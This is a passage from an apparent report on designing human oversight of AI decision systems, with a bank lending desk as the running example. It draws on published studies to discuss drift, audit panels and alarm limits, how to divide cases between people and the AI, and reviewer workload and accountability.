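The agreement rate compares the officers only with the system, so it can stay the same while both move away from the lending rule. Suppose the rule refuses 100 of every 1,000 applications and the system also recommends refusing 100. Officers change 25 recommendations from refusal to approval and 25 from approval to refusal, so they also refuse 100 and agree with the system on 95 per cent of applications. Drift could then proceed as follows.

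1. An update gives short credit histories more weight, and the system recommends refusing 110.

2. Officers who keep to the rule overturn the 10 extra refusals. They now change 60 recommendations, and agreement dips to 94 per cent.

3. After seeing many such refusals, officers come to accept a short history as a reason and let the 10 stand. The desk refuses 110, and agreement returns to 95 per cent.

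4. The supplier retrains the system on these decisions. The 10 refusals now count as correct, the system extends the pattern to similar applicants, and it recommends refusing 120.

By the time the system recommends refusing 150, the desk also refuses 150, and officers still change only 25 recommendations in each direction. If they had kept to the rule, they would be changing 100, and agreement would have fallen to 90 per cent. When agreement is 95 per cent, the desk's refusal rate must be within 5 points of the system's, but both can be any distance from the rate the rule would produce.

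*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows part of this process in an experiment with 410 people who labelled data, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions pulled people's labels towards the model's. The researchers also scored the model against those labels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they scored it against labels from people who saw no suggestions.

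*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes the whole feedback loop mathematically. If a model's recommendations have quality u, judged against the truth, people who see them make decisions of quality u + δ. The company trains the next model to copy those decisions, so that model starts at u + δ. Quality rises from version to version if people improve on each model (δ is positive) and falls if they make its output worse (δ is negative). In both cases, quality eventually settles at a stable point where people no longer change it.

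The company sees only how closely each model matches people's decisions, and the match can be just as close when accuracy is falling as when it is rising. The company can't tell which is happening unless it measures accuracy independently of those decisions.

In one task, the loop appeared harmless. Participants chose items to pack in a knapsack with a weight limit, and some received advice from one of six models. People given advice worth 72 per cent of the best possible value reached 89 per cent, and those given advice worth 92 per cent reached about 93 per cent. Sühr and colleagues infer that performance would settle at about 92 per cent if models were repeatedly retrained on participants' answers, but they never ran that retraining. Unlike loan officers, participants could also see whether they were improving on the advice, because the screen showed the value of each solution.

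### Comparing decisions with a fixed rule

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta scores AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. Luo and Gao write that "agreement is not fidelity", and test both human and AI judges against independently audited answers. A bank can apply the same principle to its lending desk.

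1. Before the first quarter begins, write down the lending rule, the reasons that do not justify a refusal, and a few dozen worked examples, including borderline ones. Date the document and lock it. Apply the rule to past applications to find out what share it refuses.

2. Each quarter, draw a random sample from all decided applications, approvals as well as refusals.

3. Give the sample to a panel whose members don't work at the lending desk and, if possible, have never used the system. They see the documents and the rule, but neither the recommendation nor the officer's decision.

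4. Compare the desk's decisions with the panel's, first by the share of refusals and then by type of error, such as refusals for a short history alone or approvals above the 35 per cent limit.

5. Set the alarm limit, and name the person who must act on it, before anyone sees the results.

Suppose the written rule refuses 10 per cent of loans, joint refusals rise by one percentage point a quarter, and agreement stays at 95 per cent. The bank samples 400 files a quarter. If nothing had changed, the share of refusals in such a sample would vary around 10 per cent with a standard error of

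√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

An alarm limit three standard errors above the expected share is therefore 14.5 per cent.

| Quarter | Joint refusals | Agreement with the system | Above 14.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 95% | No |
| 2 | 12% | 95% | No |
| 3 | 13% | 95% | No |
| 4 | 14% | 95% | No |
| 5 | 15% | 95% | Yes |

A real sample will come out a little above or below these shares. The chance that the alarm has sounded is about one in two by the end of the fourth quarter and four in five by the end of the fifth. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs in about one quarter in 500. Keeping false alarms this rare delays detection. If the bank decides 10,000 applications a quarter, by the end of the fifth quarter it has refused 1,500 more than the rule would have.

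A larger sample shortens the delay. With 1,600 files, the standard error halves, the limit falls to 12.25 per cent, and the refusal rate passes it in the third quarter. Pooling the last four quarters also gives 1,600 files, without sampling more files each quarter. The pooled average reaches 12.5 per cent by the fourth quarter, so the pooled alarm is due one quarter earlier than the simple alarm.

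The bank could count all its refusals without any sampling, but it needs the panel because a rise in refusals isn't always drift. In a recession, more applicants may exceed the repayment limit, and the desk would be following the rule by refusing them. Comparing the desk and the panel on the same files avoids a false alarm, because a recession raises refusals by both. Let b be the number of files that the desk refused and the panel would grant, and c the number that the desk granted and the panel would refuse. The desk's excess of refusals is (b − c) ÷ 400, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c) ÷ 400. If b and c are normally 8 each, the standard error is 1 point and the limit is an excess of 3 points. The drift in the example passes that limit in the fourth quarter.

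Totals can also hide drift. Suppose officers refuse 12 more applicants for short histories and approve 12 more whose repayments are too high. Then b and c both rise from 8 to 20, but the excess is still zero. The bank therefore needs a separate count and limit for each type of error.

The panel will make mistakes, which usually make drift look smaller than it is. Luo and Gao give a formula for this:

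measured change = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true change

If the panel recognises 80 per cent of the desk's wrong decisions and objects to 5 per cent of its right ones, a rise of 4 percentage points in wrong decisions raises the panel's objection rate by only 3 points. This calculation holds only while the panel's two rates stay the same. Luo and Gao advise remeasuring both rates after any change to the product, the guidelines, the model or the mix of cases.

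### When the panel drifts too

A panel that never sees the machine's output can still change its standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models, against an overall average of 17.1 per cent. Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. People may have expected more as AI improved or looked more closely at the answers, but the votes can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

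Raters' standards can also loosen over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the AI's ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second. But the score of an unchanged human idea rose by 0.44 points, and the AI's ideas showed no improvement after correction for this rise. Without the unchanged idea for comparison, the AI would have seemed to improve, though a single idea allows only an imprecise correction.

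If the bank's panel becomes stricter at the same pace as the desk, comparing them will reveal nothing, for the same reason that agreement between officer and system reveals nothing. The bank can correct for this by mixing reference files into the panel's work every quarter. These are old applications with new names and dates, and the right answer under the rule stays the same. If the panel refuses 10 of 100 reference files in the first quarter and 13 of the same 100 in the fifth, it has probably become stricter, especially if every changed verdict went from approval to refusal. The bank can then subtract 3 percentage points from the panel's current refusal rate.

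Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a correction of this kind. For 18 frequently judged models, subtracting the monthly changes in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

They also found that voters' choices between two answers showed no trend in 2024, even as voters more often judged both to be bad. The panel could therefore also judge which of two applications is stronger under the rule. These comparisons would show whether the panel still ranks applicants in the same order, but not whether it has changed its threshold for granting an application.

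### When the bank changes its mind

Some changes are deliberate. If the bank raises the repayment limit from 35 to 40 per cent of income, refusals should fall, and a panel still using the old rule would report the intended change as drift. Before the change takes effect, the panel should apply the new rule to the original sample. If the panel refused 40 of those 400 files under the old rule and refuses 32 under the new one, the expected share becomes 8 per cent and the alarm limit about 12.1 per cent.

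After an alarm, a manager may be tempted to say that 15 per cent was the policy all along. The bank can prevent this by counting a change as intended only if someone with the authority to make it signed and dated it before the decisions it is supposed to explain.

A fixed standard can also go out of date, as it did for the AI that kept rewarding elaborate vocabulary. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend that rating platforms report results under both a fixed and a current standard. A bank that does this can see how far several small, properly signed changes have together moved it from its original rule.

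### Tracing an alarm to its source

Once the alarm has sounded, the reference files help to identify the cause.

| Test | Result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference files through the old and current versions of the system | Recommendations differ | The system changed |
| Compare this quarter's applicants with last year's | More applicants of a kind on which the system often errs | The data changed |
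| Sort the system's errors by type | Errors cluster where predicted repayment and the rule conflict | The system pursues a stand-in |
| Have officers judge old files without a recommendation | They refuse files they once granted | The officers' standard moved |
| Run the first and fourth tests, and ask the supplier what it trains on | Both moved, and training uses reviewed decisions | They moved together |

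If the system and the officers drifted together, retraining the officers alone won't last, because they will keep absorbing the system's standard as they work with it. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify human decisions before a model is trained on them, or at least training only on decisions that are very likely to be right. At the bank, those would be the files on which the blind panel agreed with the desk.

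### The missing test of the whole chain

No study has yet tested the whole chain from perceived objectivity to unnoticed drift. Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment comes closest, because they changed the adviser's label and tracked both deference and people's own judgement over time. But they did not ask participants how objective they thought the adviser was, give them evidence to check, or assign anyone to notice the shift.

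Their results also raise a problem for Link 3, the claim that drift passes unnoticed because people check less. Participants judged every set of faces before they saw the network's answer, and their judgement still moved. If the same happens at a lending desk, officers could check every file fully and still miss the drift, because the standard they were checking against had moved.

An experiment on the whole chain would need to change perceived objectivity and nothing else. All participants could work with the same loan system and read the same true accuracy figure. Half would also read that the system applies the same formula to every applicant and has no stake in the outcome. The other half would read that it learned from the past decisions of branch officers, who had their own preferences. Both descriptions can be true of one system. Participants would then rate its objectivity and accuracy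 separately, to confirm that only perceived objectivity differed between the groups. Labeling the adviser as an AI wouldn't work, since the label may also change how accurate people think it is.

Over several sessions, the system would recommend refusing more and more applicants because of short credit histories, which a written rule forbids. The researchers would record which documents participants opened, how many wrong refusals they corrected, and how they judged files between sessions, when they had no recommendation. At the end, the researchers would ask participants whether the system's recommendations had changed, and how. A comparison group whose system didn't drift would show how often people report a change that never happened.

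To test whether reduced checking hides the drift, the researchers also need to control how much participants check. In each half, they would let some participants choose which documents to open and require the rest to open all of them and enter the key figures. If the neutral description makes people miss the drift only when they can skip documents, the belief hides the drift by reducing checking. If people who must check everything also miss it because of the description, the belief has some other effect, perhaps changing their standard for what counts as drift. Measuring how much people check wouldn't be enough to settle this, because those who check less may differ in other ways.

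Suppose 35 per cent of participants notice the drift when they have read the neutral description and are free to skip documents, and 50 per cent notice it in each of the other three groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that pattern, the study would need about 340 people in each of the four groups, or almost 1,400 in all, plus the comparison group. That is feasible, since Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals for their study of biased advice. Managers could take part in a smaller version, in which they see only the agreement rate and monthly totals and decide whether to pay for an audit.

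## Deciding who judges first and which cases people see

So far, the loan officer has seen every file with the system's recommendation already on the screen. The bank can instead let the system decide some files alone and give others to an officer who sees no recommendation. When an officer and the system both judge a file, the bank can choose which goes first and what the screen shows. It makes sense to start with how to divide the files, because the other choices affect only the files that a person sees.

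### When a pair does worse than one of its members

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when the person was more accurate, and to fall short of it when the AI was.

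Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the reason. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

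The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions did influence them, narrowing the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that there was no disease and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make the radiologists more accurate.

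Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined the evidence with a formula:

log odds of disease = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who correctly combines their own reading with the AI's prediction has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds. The estimates for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

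A loan officer can easily make this second mistake. Suppose the officer reads a payslip and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the application breaks the lending rule. The system gives the same estimate from the same payslip. The estimate should stay at 70 per cent, but an officer who starts from even odds and counts the payslip twice arrives at 84 per cent.

Giving an AI's prediction too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can turn a right decision into a wrong one. When the AI estimated a 20 to 60 per cent probability of disease, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although using that information correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

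The radiologists did not defer too much to the AI, so joint judgements can disappoint even without excessive trust in the machine. The result may also depend on practice, since the radiologists had seen only fifty examples of this AI's output before they started. With its help, 48 per cent of them did improve, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out mathematically when a machine should decide alone if people double count in this way. If the person and the machine have largely the same information, the machine should decide alone as soon as it is more accurate than the person. If they share less information, the machine has to be more accurate by some margin, because the person still adds something. For example, a loan officer who reads only the information the system used adds little,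 but one who also phones the applicant's employer adds more, as does one who applies the lending rule when the system was trained to predict repayment.

Looking for someone else's mistakes is closer to a reviewer's job than diagnosing disease is. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code.

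| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. The experiment did not establish why the assisted teams missed more, though they may have looked mainly where ChatGPT pointed them. The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the AI-led result doesn't show what current models can do alone, and the result for assisted teams may also be out of date.

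### Dividing the cases

A simple way to divide cases is to let the AI decide those where its confidence is high and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements, seeing for each one an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had copied the AI (73.3 per cent).

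People improved on the AI only where it was unsure. When its probability was 50 per cent, they got 62 per cent of the statements right. When it was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it. Letting the AI decide those statements and sending the others to people raised the predicted accuracy to 75.1 per cent, or to 74.8 per cent if people didn't see the AI's probability. A second experiment with new participants tested five arrangements, and the results were all within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same one.

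The experiment used GPT-4o. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the researchers estimate that people should still receive a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o. Even the best division of statements between people and GPT-5.6 Sol would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

The lending desk could gain more. Suppose the system has high confidence on 600 of 1,000 applications and gets 12 of them wrong, and has low confidence on the other 400 and gets 88 wrong. As before, officers catch 55 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. If they review everything, 90 decisions end up wrong. If they review only the 400, about 67 do. These are the 12 errors in the applications they don't review, about 40 errors they miss and about 16 correct recommendations they overturn.

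If officers reviewed the other 600 files, they would catch about 7 errors and wrongly override 29 correct recommendations. So the bank should leave those files to the system unless a missed error costs more than about 4.5 times as much as a false override. Counting the officers' time would raise that threshold.

This works only if the system's confidence reflects what the bank cares about. A system trained to predict repayment can assign high confidence to a refusal that breaks the lending rule, so refusals for a short credit history should go to an officer regardless of the system's confidence. The bank also needs to check a random sample of the files it doesn't send to officers.

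Some AI systems make worse decisions than the people they advise. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The case number determined whether the judge saw a risk score based on the arrested person's age and criminal history. Seeing the score had little effect on judges' decisions and did not make them detectably better.

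Following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges. In cases where the judge did not see the score, it recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time, while judges required it 25 per cent of the time. The judges could also use a police statement and what the defence lawyer told them. The worse it is to demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, the stronger the case for preferring the judges.

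### Using the machine to direct people's attention

A machine can also determine how many people look at a case, as it did in MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier. An AI program gave each mammogram a risk score. Under the rule described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

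The AI group found more cancers with less reading, but the single readers might still have missed dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues examined this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026) by counting interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

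| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the new arrangement narrowly met that limit. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant.

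MASAI found an improvement, whereas the chest X-ray experiment found no average benefit, but the two arrangements differ in several ways. The Swedish program assigned its scarce second readers to the women most likely to need them, and a person still read every mammogram. Because the AI group had both this sorting and help in detecting cancers, the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

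A bank could sort its cases the same way. One officer would review most recommendations, and two would separately review those most likely to be wrong, such as refusals of applicants with irregular income or repayments close to the 35 per cent limit. The bank should choose these groups using errors it has confirmed, because the system may report high confidence even when it is wrong.

### Judging before the machine

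When an officer and the system will both judge a file, the officer can go first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such steps, including asking people to decide before they saw the AI's answer, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. These steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

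Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the order of human judgment and AI advice with 240 student teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed tasks. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

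One group recorded its own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were misleading. The comparison of the two orders is based on data from 148 students.

| Result | Judged first | Saw the AI first | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% | 1.91 (1.41 to 2.59) |
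| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.55) |
| Correct with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Judging first clearly helped when the advice was misleading. Students who judged first then did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw the AI's advice first did worse. When the advice was good, judging first made no reliable difference, though the interval is also compatible with a modest loss.

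The two groups differed in more than the order of the steps. The students who judged first also had to commit to an answer, and only the other group received a prompt to reread the scenario. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

The gain would be smaller in most workplaces, where bad advice is less common than in Yan's study, in which half of the recommendations were misleading. Judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points when the advice was bad and lowered it by 1.0 point when the advice was good, though that decrease may be due to chance. Based on those figures, the overall gain would be about 0.7 points with a system that errs in 10 per cent of cases, and it would disappear below an error rate of about 6 per cent. A bank would still benefit at lower error rates if missed errors cost it much more than false overrides.

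In Yan's study, people who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's output took somewhat less time than those who saw the output first. At a bank, judging first will probably take longer, because an officer who now confirms a recommendation after a glance would have to read the file before deciding. The officers who now check least would need the most extra time.

Judging first may also make people stubborn about their first answer. Yan's students who judged first were still wrong 35 per cent of the time after seeing good advice, but the other group was wrong 34 per cent of the time, so committing to an answer doesn't seem to have been the main reason for their errors.

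*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 quiz experts playing alongside AI agents, found more evidence of stubbornness. The experts and AI did better together than either did alone. The experts failed to use a correct AI suggestion (under-reliance) in 3.9 per cent of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.7 per cent. But under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent when an AI suggestion agreed with the experts' own wrong first answer. People seem to find it much harder to give up a mistake when an AI has agreed with it.

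Judging first also can't expose errors that the officer and the system share. In the running example, officers working alone make the same mistake as the system on 20 of its 100 errors. In those 20 files, the recommendation matches the officer's own judgment, so the officer has no reason to look again.

The bank could go further and never show the officer the recommendation. Software would compare the two decisions, and a second officer would settle disagreements without knowing which decision was the system's. In the example, 260 of the 1,000 files would need this extra reading. If the second officer gets 80 per cent of them right, 52 errors remain, plus the 20 files that the first officer and the system both got wrong. The total would be 72 wrong decisions instead of 90. It might be higher in practice, because disputed files are probably harder than average.

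Another Swedish screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a similar arrangement. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set limit, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

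Not showing the recommendation may also protect the officer's own standard. Judging first is not enough, since Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the network's answer and still absorbed its bias. Yan gave the students new scenarios without AI about two weeks later. Those who had judged first got 47 per cent right and those who had seen the AI first got 41 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

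### What the screen should show

Reviewers mainly need a confidence score when they disagree with the machine, and the score helps them if it is higher when the machine is right than when it is wrong. Gor and colleagues found that in these disagreements, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at indicating who was right. A score can therefore look accurate over all cases and still be useless when the reviewer and the machine disagree. The bank can test the score on old files where officers and the system disagreed, by checking whether the system was right more often when it was more confident. If it wasn't, the bank should not show officers the score.

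Whether a recommendation helps also depends on the reviewer's own confidence. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people benefited from a model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also did better with help when they were uncertain, and worse when they were already confident that there was no disease. The bank could therefore let officers record a decision first and show them the recommendation only for files they mark as doubtful. Officers who are confidently wrong would get no help, so the software should still compare their decisions with the model's.

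People judge about as accurately when they see one of three probability levels as when they see the AI's exact probability. In the fact-checking experiment, predicted accuracy was 73.5 per cent with exact probabilities, 73.2 per cent with three levels and 67.3 per cent with no AI information. The second experiment also found no detectable difference between the two formats. A bank can therefore use "probably within the rule", "uncertain" and "probably outside the rule" instead of exact percentages, provided that it checks how often each label is right.

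Any display of the AI's confidence also affects how carefully people check its output. The fact-checkers spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI displayed complete certainty than when it displayed a probability of 50 per cent. This saves effort if the confident outputs are correct, but makes confident errors harder to catch.

People can also rely too little on an accurate AI because they overestimate their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues found that 29 per cent of the statements their participants called definitely false were true. They attribute the fact-checkers' reluctance to follow the AI almost entirely to this overconfidence, not to distrust of the AI. Telling officers how accurate the system is would do little to correct overconfidence, but showing them how often their own overrides were right might help more.

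Explanations can raise people's trust in an AI without helping them detect its errors. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with AI help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. The bank can judge an explanation by how much work it saves an officer who wants to verify the recommendation.

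An explanation such as "This applicant's profile resembles those of borrowers who defaulted" sounds professional but gives the officer nothing to check. The misleading recommendations in Yan's study also sounded professional, and nearly half of the answers copied them when students saw the AI first. Showing "Monthly income used: 2,100 euros" beside the matching line of the payslip lets the officer spot a wrong figure in seconds. However, this display draws attention to the evidence the system used and away from anything it ignored. Listing the documents the system did not read would help.

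The bank can test an explanation by showing it to half the officers. If they catch more errors than the other half without overriding more correct recommendations, the explanation helps them detect errors. If they accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong, the explanation has only raised their trust.

### Choosing an arrangement

The best arrangement depends on how much harm an error does, how many cases there are and how easily a person can verify an output. Here, an output is easy to verify if a person can check it against the documents and a written rule within a few minutes. The harm should include losses to the people affected, which can move the lending desk from the top half of the table to the bottom half.

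No experiment has compared all these arrangements, so the table combines results from separate studies with the calculations above. An operator should first try its chosen arrangement on part of the work. Under every arrangement, people also need to judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing the recommendation.

| Cost of an error | Volume | Checking | Who sees the case | Order and screen |
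|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Easy | The machine alone, except for the random sample | No recommendation shown in the sample |
| Low | High | Hard | The machine alone where its confidence has proved reliable, a person for the rest | The person works without the recommendation |
| Low | Low | Easy or hard | Whichever of the two is more accurate alone | No joint review |
| High | High | Easy | One reviewer for low-risk cases, two for high-risk cases | The machine's figures beside the source documents |
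| High | High | Hard | One reviewer for low-risk cases, two for high-risk cases | Reviewers judge first, and another person settles disagreements with the machine |
| High | Low | Easy | One reviewer for every case | The reviewer judges first, then sees the machine's figures beside the source documents |
| High | Low | Hard | Two reviewers for every case | Both judge separately before seeing the recommendation, with a confidence level only if it has predicted errors in past disputes |

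## Giving the reviewer time, authority and skill

Even a well-chosen arrangement fails if the officer has no time to read the payslips or if their manager resents overrides. The bank therefore has to design the job as carefully as the screen, starting with what the reviewer needs in order to do it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions are met. The reviewer needs the causal power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and enough epistemic access to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The reviewer also needs the self-control to decide on an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their due weight.

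The override button on the screen seems to give the lending officer causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only appear to change something. The bank can check for these by tracing its last 100 overrides to the letters the applicants received. If a branch manager routinely restores the system's recommendation without reading the file, the officer's button is a pseudo-option. A veto that the officer must use within sixty seconds is also a pseudo-option if reading the file takes several minutes.

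To have epistemic access, the officer needs the documents, the lending rule and some knowledge of where the system tends to fail. A supervisor can pick ten files, ask the officer which document would settle whether each recommendation is right, and check whether the officer can open it from the review screen.

Self-control depends on the job as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. At the bank, if officers caught a smaller share of planted errors every afternoon, that would suggest a problem with the shift pattern rather than with individual officers.

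Conflicting duties can weaken a reviewer's intention to oversee a system properly. An officer who earns a bonus for closing files quickly has a reason to confirm recommendations, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as an obstacle to oversight. A dull job can instead lead reviewers to reject recommendations, and Sterz and colleagues mention reviewers who might deliberately override outputs to feel needed.

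The four conditions come from philosophical accounts of responsibility and from research on work, and nobody has established how much of each is enough. They help diagnose why a desk fails, but a desk that seems to meet all four still has to show an adequate catch rate.

### The arithmetic of workload

Suppose one officer has to review 400 files in an eight-hour day. That leaves

8 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds per file

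Subtracting an hour and a half for breaks, calls and meetings cuts an officer's time per file from 72 seconds to less than a minute. To judge whether this is enough, the bank can time officers as they decide old files without a recommendation. If they take nine minutes on average, even 72 seconds is only 13 per cent of the time an unaided decision takes.

Checking can be faster than deciding, but mainly when the recommendation is wrong. An officer who finds one contradiction can stop reading and object. To confirm a recommendation properly, the officer has to rule out contradictions in all the relevant documents, which takes nearly as long as deciding from scratch. Since most recommendations are right, a careful officer will spend most of the day confirming them.

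The standard exponential model of search, used earlier to work out how long to check, gives a rough idea of what 72 seconds can achieve:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−t ÷ κ)

Here t is the time spent looking and κ is the average time needed to find an error. If κ is five minutes, the officer has a 21 per cent chance of finding an error in 72 seconds. But if the officer needs 45 of those seconds to open the documents, the chance falls to 9 per cent. At that rate, the officer would catch three or four of the 40 wrong recommendations among the 400.

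An officer can catch more errors by reviewing fewer files. If the lending system divides its work as in the earlier example, it has high confidence on 240 of the 400 files and gets about 5 of them wrong. The other 160 contain about 35 errors. An officer who reviews only those 160 has three minutes for each, including the time to open the documents, and has a 36 per cent chance of finding each error. The officer would catch about 13 errors, nearly four times as many as by reviewing all 400 files in the same working day. Catching 80 per cent of the errors in those 160 files would take almost 24 hours of reading, or a working day for three officers.

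Too many cases can also reduce a reviewer's motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they used what they had learned of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or when they concentrated on borderline cases.

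The participants also wanted a clear account of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the result and contact with other reviewers. The four workshops were small and did not test whether meeting these wishes helps reviewers catch more errors. Still, a bank that wants its officers to care about reviewing should be wary of giving them a job they can't do well.

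### Holding reviewers to account

Telling existing officers that they will have to answer for their decisions would cost less than hiring more officers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Experiments on whether making people accountable helps have had mixed results.

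*Check the box!* describes earlier flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a study of 52 students who did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

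In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so conscientious pilots may have been more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

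*Check the box!* compared two messages given to people who were choosing job applicants with an AI system. Telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more, but telling them about errors in the system did. An officer doesn't learn what to look for from a reminder of responsibility. If the bank has time for only one message, that message should describe the system's recent mistakes.

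Accountability can also make reviewers less willing to object. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may avoid overriding when they can't explain their doubts well. The same happens if the bank notices mistaken overrides more often than missed errors. An officer who cares only about avoiding blame will override when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds

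b ÷ (b + m)

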